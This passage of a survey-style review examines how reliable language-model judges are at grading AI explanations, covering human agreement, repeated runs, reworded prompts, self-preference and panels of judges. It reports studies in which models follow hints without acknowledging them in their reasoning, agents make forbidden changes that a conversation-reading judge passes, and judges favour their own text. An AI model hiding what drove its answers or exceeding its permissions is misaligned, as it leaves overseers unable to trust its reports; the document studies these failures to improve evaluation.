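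To test this diagnosis, the researchers edited the misgraded explanations, either replacing the ambiguous words or removing the accurate statements so that only the vague ones remained. The panel then scored 85% of the borderline explanations correctly. This result supports the diagnosis, but it is not an estimate of the panel's accuracy, because the edits removed the features that had caused the errors.

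Belouadah and colleagues do not state how many experts graded the explanations or how well the experts agreed with each other. A kappa of 0.6 could therefore be close to the best possible result or well short of it.

*Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, 2026) used a less formal human check. GPT-5 graded explanations of why programs had failed at Lunar Lander and at Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a slippery grid with holes in it. One author read all the explanations and compared GPT-5's scores with their own assessment. This author found the scores mostly reliable, although GPT-5 rated very short answers too highly for conciseness. The paper calls the comparison a plausibility check and gives no agreement figure. The check could reveal a badly broken judge, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-5 was wrong.

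The TriEx poker study compared its judges with a rule-based checker instead. All three studies tested their judges in some way, but none reports a figure for human agreement that would put the results in context.

### Many graders, few explanations

Having many graders does not solve the problem if they all grade the same few explanations. *XAI-ARENA* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of explanations for conventional prediction models, such as one that predicts whether a customer will leave a phone company. The explanations came from standard explainable AI (XAI) methods. SHAP and LIME list how much each input pushed the prediction up or down, while DiCE lists input changes that would have led to a different prediction.

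GPT-5.4 rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including simplicity, clarity, actionability and faithfulness. It rated them in four roles: a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user with no technical background. It made about 138,000 ratings in total.

Forty-eight people rated six explanations of a single customer's case. The main analysis used the four that were text only. For each explanation and quality, Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the average human rating with GPT-5.4's average rating over the four roles. The Spearman correlation across the 32 pairs of averages was 0.693.

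The 32 pairs behind this figure mix differences between explanations with differences between qualities. Across the full study, GPT-5.4's ratings averaged 5.7 for clarity and 2.9 for actionability. If people also find these explanations easier to read than to act on, the two sets of ratings will correlate even if GPT-5.4 can't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

The correlations for each quality avoid this problem, but each is based on four explanations. The table shows six of them, along with the share of variation in GPT-5.4's ratings associated with its role.

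| Quality | Correlation with people, over four explanations | Variation associated with the role |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 1.00 | 71% |
| Interpretability | 0.63 | 63% |
| Clarity | 0.39 | 60% |
| Actionability | −0.89 | 47% |
| Faithfulness | 0.80 | 7% |
| Transparency | 1.00 | 4% |

If there are no ties, a random ranking of four items has a one-in-six chance of a correlation of 0.8 or more, so even the high values are weak evidence. The paper describes these figures as exploratory. The actionability result is still a warning, because GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order to people. In the full study, it rated DiCE highest for actionability. But one of DiCE's suggestions for changing a prediction was to raise a customer's total charges from about 221 to over 8,000, which would not help many people decide what to do.

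The comparison also applies only to GPT-5.4. When the researchers gave Mistral Small 4 the same prompts, its simplicity ratings had a correlation of just 0.09 with GPT-5.4's.

### What the role prompts changed

As the table shows, the role made a big difference to ratings of simplicity but hardly any to ratings of faithfulness. GPT-5.4 rated simplicity 1.84 points lower on average as an end user than as a developer. This makes sense because a chart of input weights can be simple for a developer and baffling for a customer, but whether it reflects the model's workings does not depend on who reads it.

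The prompts contributed to this difference. The end user's prompt was about getting "a clear, simple explanation", while the developer's was about debugging. Fleischhauer and colleagues did not check whether real developers, managers and end users would differ in the same way, because the comparison with human graders averaged over the roles. All four sets of ratings came from one model, although some researchers use such roles as a panel.

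Faithfulness ratings that stay the same across roles can still be wrong. The researchers checked them with a test that does not involve people. They removed the inputs that a SHAP or LIME explanation ranked as most important, one after another, and measured how much the model's output changed. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change a lot. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.127 with the test results, so the explanations it rated higher tended to do slightly worse on the test.

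The same ratings did correlate with stability, at between 0.66 and 0.75 depending on the measure. An explanation is stable if it stays similar when the input changes slightly. But Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that SHAP explanations were generally more stable than LIME ones and also received higher faithfulness ratings. That alone could produce a strong correlation, even if GPT-5.4 could not tell a stable SHAP explanation from an unstable one.

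The prompt stated which method had produced each explanation, and this alone may have led GPT-5.4 to rate SHAP 2.23 points higher than LIME for faithfulness. It could have learned from its training data that SHAP has the better reputation. Calculating the correlations separately for SHAP and LIME, or hiding the names, would help to show whether the names influenced its ratings.

Stability is also a poor measure of faithfulness. A method that produced the same list of inputs for every customer would be perfectly stable, but most of its explanations would be wrong. The removal test measures faithfulness more directly, but it is also imperfect because a model may behave strangely when important inputs are missing.

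### What people can and cannot grade

People are a good reference for clarity because clarity depends on how readers respond. An explanation that confuses most of its intended readers is unclear, whatever score the judge gives it. The graders need to resemble those readers, since computer scientists may follow an explanation that confuses a hotel guest.

The same goes for usefulness, and researchers can also watch what people do. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people to identify iris species from petal and sepal measurements. People worked with a LIME explanation, similar examples or no explanation, then rated how much help they had received. GPT-4o and a small Mistral model did the same tasks 38 times each.

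The models' average ratings were statistically indistinguishable from people's on only one of five qualities, understandability, and only when there was an explanation to rate. Even this is weak evidence of agreement, because two groups can give the same average rating while preferring different explanations. In the more informative identification task, people's accuracy depended on whether they had an explanation, but GPT-4o's did not change significantly. An explanation can therefore help people without affecting GPT-4o's accuracy, so a judge's own performance is a poor guide to how useful an explanation is to people.

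Faithfulness is different because readers can't see it. A person who reads the hotel agent's sentence about the five-minute walk has no more access to the agent's workings than the judge does. The participants in XAI-Arena rated how closely each explanation reflected the model's "real reasoning", but they saw only the explanations. The correlation of 0.80 for faithfulness can therefore show, at most, that people and GPT-5.4 judged the same explanations believable.

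Namazov and colleagues' results show how much human approval and faithfulness can differ. One of their automatic methods, MaRC, did well on two tests of faithfulness. When the court model was given only the fragments MaRC picked, it kept much more of its confidence than with random fragments (0.61 against 0.25, where 1 is best). Removing MaRC's fragments also lowered the model's confidence more than removing random ones (0.78 against 0.45). But the expert found that in seven of the ten cases, the fragments neither supported nor justified a violation. Many extracts from the automatic methods were scraps such as "stated that, based".

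If those fragments drove the predictions, the explanations were faithful, and the expert's low grades are a fair criticism of the court model. A judge that agreed perfectly with the expert would then mark down faithful explanations. The evidence that the fragments mattered is not conclusive, because several other methods did better than MaRC in another test, which deletes the fragments and retrains the model.

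### Graders who have evidence

People can arguably grade faithfulness if they have evidence of how the system works. Khan and colleagues' graders knew the role of each component. In Belouadah and colleagues' study, the evidence was a set of estimates of what influenced each action.

In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues gave the agents a circuit of ten components that helps Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, add three numbers. No program specified what these components should do, so the researchers worked it out by changing the components and observing the effects. Three people then graded the agents' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only one right and seven wrong, although its descriptions had received the highest scores on the main benchmark. It often mistook a signal that accompanied the right answer for a cause of it.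 Such a description can be quite convincing to someone who has not seen the experimental results.

In these cases, people mainly decide whether a piece of free text matches the evidence. If the evidence is an exact reference, such as the calculation for denied requests, a few people can check a sample of these matches and a program can do the rest. Errors in the evidence can also make the grades wrong. Belouadah and colleagues' influence estimates, for example, came from a single method, and another method could have ranked the measurements differently.

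For the hotel agent, the graders would need the results of the engineers' reruns with altered listings. A careful reader with those results could see that the five-minute walk was not the reason, even without expertise in language models. The judge should receive the same results, so that the comparison measures how well it uses evidence about the agent's behavior rather than whether it and the graders find the same sentences convincing.

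## Repeating the judgment and replacing the judge

Planted faults, recorded facts and human grades all take work to prepare. Researchers can learn something about a judge without any of them by having the same explanation graded twice and checking whether the verdict changes. They can keep everything the same for the second grading or change one thing.

| What changes | What a different verdict suggests |
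|---|---|
| Nothing | The judge's verdicts vary at random |
| The wording of the question | The judge is sensitive to phrasing |
| A label, such as the author's name | Something irrelevant influences the judge |
| The model that judges | The two models read the same question or text differently |
| The question itself | The result depends on how the researchers define the property |

A verdict can survive all of these changes and still be wrong.

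### Running the same judge again

Even at temperature 0, a judge does not always repeat its verdict, because the software that runs the model is not fully deterministic. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AURA-Eval*, where judges assessed agents that use software tools. Each agent received the record of a task up to a risky moment, such as a scheduled shutdown while a video editor was still running, and wrote its next thought and action. Judges then labeled how far the agent recognized the risk in its thought, what type of action it took and whether the action was safe. Labeling recognition is the closest of the three to grading an explanation, because the judge has to interpret the agent's written reasoning.

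Three judges each labeled 243 samples three times. A judge's three labels matched on 86.6% to 98.8% of the samples, depending on the judge and the question. The table shows these rates beside each judge's accuracy, measured against labels that people had agreed on.

| Judge | Recognition: same label three times | Recognition: correct | Safety: same label three times | Safety: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
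| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.1% | 59.8% | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 53.7% | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.6% | 64.6% | 97.6% | 73.8% |

Opus gave the same recognition label in all three runs for 78 of the 82 samples, but only 49 of its 82 labels were correct. If the accuracy figure comes from one of these runs, Opus made at least 29 of its 33 errors in all three. Gemini was the most accurate judge on this question, although its labels were the least consistent across runs.

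These accuracy figures are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, because the sample deliberately included many cases on which judges had disagreed. People found the recognition question hard too, with all three annotators choosing the same label for only half of the samples.

A repeatability figure means little without the number of runs, because full agreement becomes less likely as runs are added. If a judge has a 90% chance of passing a borderline explanation, two runs will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but three runs will all agree only 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³).

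Averaging several runs of the same judge reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose each score is the right score plus a constant bias and a random error with standard deviation σ. Averaging n runs reduces the standard deviation of the random error to σ/√n but doesn't change the bias. If σ is 0.6, averaging nine runs reduces it to 0.2, but a judge that scores fluent explanations one point too high will still have a one-point bias.

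### Models that grade themselves

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, combined repeated runs with a test for self-preference. The researchers, who work at the payments company Visa, had five models explain why some types of business are riskier than others for a payment network, for example because of fraud. Each model then scored all five sets of explanations, including its own, from 0 to 10 on criteria such as accuracy and completeness. According to the paper, each judge scored each set ten times, in independent runs at temperature 0.7, which allows more variation.

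The published prompt casts some doubt on those runs because it instructs the judge to run ten samples itself, then compute and report their mean and standard deviation. If the software sent this prompt only once, the judge may have generated a plausible spread without running ten samples. In one published example, GPT-5.1's scores on the five criteria average 9.22, but its reported total is 9.02, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Anyone measuring repeatability should call the judge separately for each sample and compute the statistics in code.

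To measure self-grading, Wang and colleagues took the average score a model gave its own explanations and subtracted the average score the other four judges gave them. The difference was −0.33 for GPT-5.1, −0.31 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, +0.21 for Perplexity Sonar, +0.71 for Grok 4 and +0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hiding which model wrote each explanation made the differences 25.8% smaller on average but did not reverse any of them.

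So models do not always favor themselves, at least on this measure. But a negative difference does not show that a model is harder on its own work than on others', because a judge that gives everyone low scores would also get one. Scores from 26 payment experts are consistent with this second explanation. The models' scores were 0.46 points higher than the experts' on average, and those from GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were closest to the experts'. To isolate self-preference, we would also need to compare each judge's scores for the other models' explanations with its peers' scores. A judge that scores its own text 0.33 points below its peers' scores and everyone else's text 0.50 points below favors itself by 0.17 points. Each model also wrote only one set of explanations, so ten runs provide little evidence of how it would grade its other work.

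Shang and colleagues tested whether judges favor agents from their own company. A majority vote of three judges decided whether an action was safe, and four of the agents came from the same companies as the judges. For each of those four, the researchers replaced the judge from the agent's company with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and regraded 250 samples. The share of actions labeled safe fell by 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.0 percentage points.

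All four shifts are in the direction we would expect if judges favored their own company's models, but they are small, and every confidence interval includes zero. The question also left less room for favoritism than a quality score would have, because the prompt described the specific risk the action had to avoid. However, the other two judges could outvote the replaced one, so an individual judge's favoritism may be larger than these figures suggest.

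### Rewording the question

A judge that gives the same verdict each time it sees a prompt may give a different one when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two such prompts on ten questions, with two judges and 20 runs of each. For several questions, the majority verdict over the 20 runs changed with the prompt. Running the original prompt another 20 times would not have revealed this. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the rewording may not be the only cause of the changes.

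Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran a larger and cleaner test, with 25 judges and 880 items. For example, one prompt asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another whether it was "accurate". Judges can also change their verdict for no reason, so the researchers repeated prompts without changes as well. The cost of rewording is

agreement across two wordings − agreement on the same wording.

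Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt stayed the same, but only 79.2% of the time when the wording changed, a loss of 20.6 points. These are the average losses over the judges that repeated themselves at least 90% of the time:

| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
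| The same ratings, reduced to high (4 or 5) and low | 2 | 7.4 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 2 | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | 2 | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 2 | 3.4 |

Merging the five ratings into two removes more than half of the loss on coherence, so much of that loss comes from the number of points on the scale. Most of the changed ratings moved by only one point, but that can still turn a pass into a fail if the pass mark is 4.

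Judges with a lot of random variation can look misleadingly good on this measure. If p and q are a judge's probabilities of giving each answer under the two wordings, the expected result for an item is

−½ Σ (p − q)².

Rewording a prompt can change a judge's pass rate substantially but barely reduce its agreement with itself if the judge is already inconsistent on identical prompts. If a judge always repeats itself on the same prompt, but rewording changes its verdict from pass to fail on 20% of the explanations, its agreement falls by 20 points. If a judge instead passes every explanation with a probability of 70% under one wording and 50% under the other, its pass rate also falls by 20 points, but its agreement falls by only 4. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results for judges that repeat themselves less than 90% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 5.4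 points on coherence, but it gave the same rating to an identical prompt only 67% of the time.

A judge's consistency also depends on the software that runs it. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent it 50 items at once, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. A stability test should use the same setup as the real grading.

The study did not include explanations of agents' decisions or any OpenAI judges, and no independent reviewer checked that the paired prompts called for the same judgment. Its results on the coherence task are still a useful warning, because many judges of explanations also use five-point scales.

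The measure also doesn't reflect accuracy. A judge that gives the same wrong answer under both wordings for every item gets a perfect score. The first version of *JudgeSense*, which its creators later withdrew, always put the correct candidate first in tasks with two options, and most judges had perfect stability scores on those tasks. A judge that ignored the text and always chose the first option would have looked both stable and accurate.

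### Do a judge's reasons drive its verdict?

Judges usually give a reason with each verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether irrelevant labels affect these reasons. Five small open models compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases written by one model. The researchers labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older kind of summarizing program. They then swapped the labels, replaced them with an uninformative badge or removed them, without changing the summaries.

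Some judges' reasons shifted toward the labels even when their verdicts did not change. In an automatic comparison of meanings, about 43% of Mistral-7B's reasons leaned toward the label, as did 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's and at most about 10% for each of the other three judges. A reason that changes to suit a label while the verdict stays the same is a poor guide to what produced the verdict. This evidence is indirect, though, because a judge could reach the same verdict for different reasons each time.

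A simpler reason for doubt is that the published prompt requires the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict.

Tapwal and colleagues also tried the opposite order. Judges first wrote notes with quotations from the texts, then scored the summaries using only those notes, and then gave a verdict. When the researchers showed swapped labels and then revealed the true ones, these judges changed their verdicts 5% to 22% of the time, compared with 76% to 85% for judges with the plain prompt.

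Part of this improvement may come from ties. Without labels, judges almost never declared a tie under the plain prompt, but they declared one for 82% to 94% of pairs when they wrote the evidence first. A tie is sensible when the two summaries are paraphrases, but a judge that nearly always declares one has few preferences for a label to change. The experiment does not show how well the method works when one summary is clearly better.

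The paper reports no confidence intervals, and one of its results is hard to believe. For cases where the verdict stayed the same, it measures how much the reasons changed, using (1 − cosine similarity)/2, and reports values of 0.75 to 0.81. These values imply a similarity between −0.5 and −0.62, so the two comments on the same summaries would have to be close to opposites.

A more direct test would be to edit the judge's notes before it gives its verdict. If the notes record that an explanation contradicts the log, and reversing that statement doesn't change the score, the notes are not determining the score. Some of Ghafouri's medical judges noted a contradiction and still labeled the record safe, which suggests that this can happen.

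### Three classifiers and the same 10,276 traces

Changing the judge can have a much larger effect than running the same judge again. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, studied 12 open reasoning models that answered 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Young used three classifiers to decide whether the model's chain of thought in these cases acknowledged the hint, and counted it as faithful if it did.

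- A program searched the text for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It labeled 74.4% of the cases faithful.
- A pipeline started with the same search, then sent the cases without a match to three language models, which decided by majority vote. It labeled 82.6% faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case separately and labeled 69.7% faithful.

Young attributes the differences mainly to two readings of "acknowledge". For example, a model might write that the professor suggested B, then work through the chemistry and say it also arrived at B. The search finds a mention of the hint and labels the text faithful. Sonnet's task is to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. It treats the chemistry as the stated reason and the professor's suggestion as a passing remark, so it labels the text unfaithful.

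The experiment already provides evidence that the hint affected the answer, since the model had answered differently without it (although a few models may have switched by chance). Neither classifier measures that effect. They judge what the text says about the hint, and they differ in how much the model must acknowledge. Counting mentions is enough to learn whether a reader could discover the hint, but judging whether the model was honest about its reasons requires checking whether the text says the answer depended on the hint. By that stricter standard, the chemistry in this example would be misleading.

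The disagreement was greatest for "sycophancy" hints, in which someone suggests an answer. The pipeline and Sonnet both labeled 1,095 of these cases faithful and 54 unfaithful. The pipeline alone labeled 883 faithful, and Sonnet alone labeled 2 faithful. Their kappa follows from these counts:

p_o = (1,095 + 54) / 2,034 = 0.565

The pipeline labeled 1,978 of the 2,034 cases faithful (97.2%), and Sonnet labeled 1,097 faithful (53.9%), so

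p_e = 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.537

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

Kappa is only 0.06 because the two classifiers rejected such different numbers of cases. With those totals, the highest possible kappa is also about 0.06. Sonnet rejected 54 of the 56 cases that the pipeline rejected, plus 883 others. The two classifiers mostly ranked the cases in a similar order but used very different thresholds for rejection.

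The other hints suggested an answer through the model's supposed earlier answer ("consistency"), the question's metadata, the grading code ("grader") or information the model should not have had ("unethical").

| Hint | Both faithful | Pipeline only | Sonnet only | Both unfaithful | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 0.11 |
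| Metadata | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 0.35 |

Different standards cannot explain all of these disagreements. A text that gives the hint as a reason must also mention it, so a perfect count of mentions would include every case that Sonnet accepted. But Sonnet alone accepted 722 cases, about a quarter of all the disagreements. Some involved indirect references, such as when a model wrote that an answer fit the "expected format" and Sonnet counted this as a reference to the metadata. In other cases, one of the classifiers may have made a mistake.

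Two judges can produce similar totals while disagreeing on individual cases. For grader hints, the pipeline labeled 80.6% of cases faithful and Sonnet labeled 77.7%, but they gave different verdicts on 543 of the 2,829 cases, or 19%.

### How the ranking changed

The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. The table gives the rates and ranks of four of the 12 models.

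| Model | Pipeline | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% (2nd) | 89.9% (1st) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

A developer looking for the most faithful model would choose Qwen3.5-27B based on the pipeline's results but reject it based on Sonnet's. Both classifiers ranked DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale near the top and Seed-1.6-Flash last. The Spearman correlation between their rankings was 0.67, but with only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

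Differences in which hints the models followed may have contributed to the reversal. Sonnet was much stricter than the pipeline about sycophancy hints, so a model that mostly followed those would fall in Sonnet's ranking even if it wrote about each type of hint the same way other models did. The published tables give rates by model and by hint type, but not for each model on each hint type.

### What Young's comparison leaves open

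No person labeled the cases, so the study cannot show which classifier was more accurate under either definition. Young presents it as a study of how much the measurements vary and does not claim that any of them is correct. All three classifiers also read only the visible text.

The pipeline and Sonnet differed in several ways, including the models, the intended standard and the use of a pattern search. The pipeline's judges received only the first 4,000 characters of each trace. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap would remain if two models had the same prompt and text. A cleaner design would give both prompts to both models.

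The figures for the pattern search are less certain than the others. Its results by model add up to the reported 74.4%, but its results by type of hint add up to about 82%, so at least one set must contain an error. The totals for the pipeline and Sonnet are consistent with both breakdowns, so the 12.9-point gap between them is the safest result to cite.

Young also compares these results with an earlier study by Anthropic researchers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. The rate for that model was 94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with Sonnet. The earlier study used different prompts and a different version of the model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the classifiers.

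### Three judges with the same ranking

Replacing the judge had much less effect in *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Several agents, each given different information about a patient, built a shared record. One agent's information was misleading. A judge then decided which facts from a list of single facts the record supported. The score was the share of facts the record handled correctly, by keeping true ones and leaving out false ones.

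The researchers compared seven settings. In six, one of three models used either a standard or a new method of collaboration. In the seventh, the complete and correct information was available from the start. GPT-4o, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Qwen3-235B-A22B all judged the results.

| Setting | GPT-4o's score | Gemini's score | Qwen's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete information | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.880 |
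| New method, Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.816 | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| New method, GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.708 | 0.725 |
| New method, Qwen3-32B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Standard method, Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.443 | 0.404 | 0.406 |
| Standard method, Qwen3-32B | 0.424 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Standard method, GPT-4o | 0.280 | 0.223 | 0.219 |

The three judges ranked the settings identically, with a Spearman correlation of 1. GPT-4o gave slightly higher scores than the others throughout, by up to 0.06, but the gap was about the same for neighboring settings.

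The judges agreed less about individual records. Two judges' scores for the same record differed by about 0.13 on average, or roughly one fact in eight. These differences largely canceled out over more than a thousand cases, so the ranking is much more reliable than the score for any one record.

All three judges received the same prompt and had to decide only whether the text supported a particular fact. Two human annotators also agreed closely on this task, with a kappa of 0.84, and GPT-4o had kappas of 0.76 and 0.68 with them. Checking for a fact is easier than grading an explanation for faithfulness, so the result may not carry over to judges of explanations.

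### Judges and other evaluators of agents

Researchers can also replace a judge with something other than a language model. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared four ways of grading whether customer-service agents had handled a request correctly. The results show how much an evaluator's verdict can depend on the information it receives, although the study did not grade explanations.

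The agents handled 2,160 requests in tau2-bench, a simulated airline and online shop, while the software recorded every change to the customer database. In one case, a customer asked to cancel a booking, and the agent canceled it even though the rules did not allow it to. The conversation ended politely. A judge that read the conversation passed the agent, but the benchmark's scoring failed it because the final database did not match the correct one.

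The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the requests, but its verdicts matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. Repeating the judgment and replacing the judge can each miss a different kind of failure.

| Evaluator | What it uses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | The final database and the correct one | A broken rule on the way to the correct result |
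| Language-model judge | The conversation | A forbidden change that the agent handled politely |
| The same judge with the rules | The conversation and the company's policy | Mostly the same forbidden changes |
| Simple program | Whether the request called for a change, and whether one happened | The wrong change, when some change was necessary |

Two people labeled 120 of the requests and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The judge passed 10 or 11 of those 11, even when it had the rules or the full conversation. A stronger judge passed 6. When given the rules, the stronger judge caught all 11, but it also marked as failures most of the requests that the agent had handled correctly.

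The simple program caught all 11 without using a language model, but it had information from the benchmark about whether each request called for a change, which companies rarely have for real customers. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for the stronger judge's detection rate of 5 in 11 runs from 21% to 72%.

### When a new judge changes the finding

Suppose researchers compare the explanations of two agents, X and Y. If b(X) and b(Y) are the judge's systematic errors on each agent's explanations, then on average

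measured difference = true difference + b(X) − b(Y).

A judge that is equally generous to both agents inflates their scores but preserves the difference between them. Replacing it with a judge that is equally strict with both would lower the scores without changing the ranking. The ranking can reverse if a judge's errors depend on which agent it is grading.

In Young's study, the pipeline rated Qwen3.5-27B 27.0 points above OLMo-3.1-32B. Replacing the pipeline with Sonnet lowered Qwen's rate by 30.6 points and raised OLMo's by 9.1, which put OLMo 12.7 points ahead. In Wan and colleagues' study, no setting's score moved by more than about 0.06, and the scores of neighboring settings moved together.

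Replacing a judge is also less likely to change a ranking when the agents' original scores are far apart. In *AURA-Eval*, it changed the share of safe actions by at most 2.0 points. That could reverse the order of two agents a point apart, but it could not close the 12.9-point gap between the closest frontier and open-weight agents.

Replacing the judge is more likely to change a finding about a level, such as "about 80% of these explanations are faithful", than a finding about a large difference. The level depends directly on how strict the judge is. If an agent needs 80% to be released, a slightly stricter judge could reverse the decision without changing any ranking.

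For the hotel agent, researchers could therefore change the judge in two stages. They would first give a second model the same prompt, listings and log to see whether the result depends on the model. They would then keep the model and change the question from "Do the listings support the stated reason?" to "Would the agent have booked the Harbour if it were a forty-minute walk away?" The second change could reverse the verdict on the explanation even if both judges answer correctly, because the listings support what the agent said about the walk, but the agent chose by the number of reviews.

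A finding that holds when the judge is replaced can still be wrong, because different models can make the same mistake. For example, the three judges that counted reports of a teammate's error as falsehoods were all following the same faulty scoring rule.

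## Combining several judges and several kinds of evidence

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to add more judges. Studies with human graders usually employ several so that one person's quirks don't distort the results, and models have quirks too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models check 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the share of their mistakes that came from accepting wrong answers, rather than rejecting right ones, differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. A group that mixes strict and lenient judges should lean less in either direction than many of its members do alone.

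People use "several views" for quite different arrangements, which remove different errors.

| Arrangement | For the hotel agent | Errors it can remove | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model in several roles | The same judge reads the explanation as a manager, an auditor and a skeptic | Oversights, random variation, a one-sided prompt | The model's own blind spots |
| Several models | Judges from three companies read it | One model's unusual strictness, or its preference for its own text | Mistakes the models share |
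| Several kinds of evidence | A judge reads it, a program checks the log, and engineers rerun the agent with altered listings | Mistakes that any reader of the text would make | Faults in the evidence, or a badly chosen question |

Only the reruns could show that the agent chose the Harbour because of its number of reviews. *TriEx* combined several kinds of evidence and used six models to carry out the audit.

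### The arithmetic of voting and averaging

Suppose three judges each give the right verdict on 80% of explanations, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, the figure is 98%. But if the judges always err on the same explanations, the majority is right 80% of the time, however many judges there are.

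Voting can also reduce accuracy. If independent judges are each right less than half the time, a majority of them is right even less often. A judge with good overall accuracy can easily miss more than half the faults of one kind. With the best prompt in Fox and colleagues' study of clinical notes, for example, the judge caught 37% of the notes with omissions. A majority of three independent judges with that detection rate would catch only 31%.

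For averaged scores, suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in the average of n judges is

σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

At r = 0.5, nine judges are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent judges. A hundred judges are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/r, which is 2.

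The formula does not cover a constant bias that all the judges share. Averaging the judges' scores cannot remove this bias, just as averaging repeated runs cannot remove one judge's bias.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The value of a panel depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate. Kohli (2026) measured this correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared the judges' answers with the majority label from 100 people.

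The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would have expected fewer than one such item.

People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the right answers are fixed. In the main test, having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

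Choosing judges from different companies helped only slightly. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.44, while pairs from different developers averaged 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each developer, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges.

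These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer models will not necessarily differ more from one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. According to the paper, Goel and colleagues (2025) separately reached the same conclusion about more capable models.

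Models built for a different purpose can also share these mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with specialized decision models. One decision model was confident but wrong in 84 cases. In 73 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, but if they are right, using the median verdict instead would have corrected at most 11 of the 84 errors.

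### Panels against the best single judge

*SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether answers are correct. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared two responses containing advertising and predicted which one people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. The table compares each of these panels, and Kohli's, with its best member.

| Test | Judges in the panel | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge's accuracy |
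|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main test | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, same task with other sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
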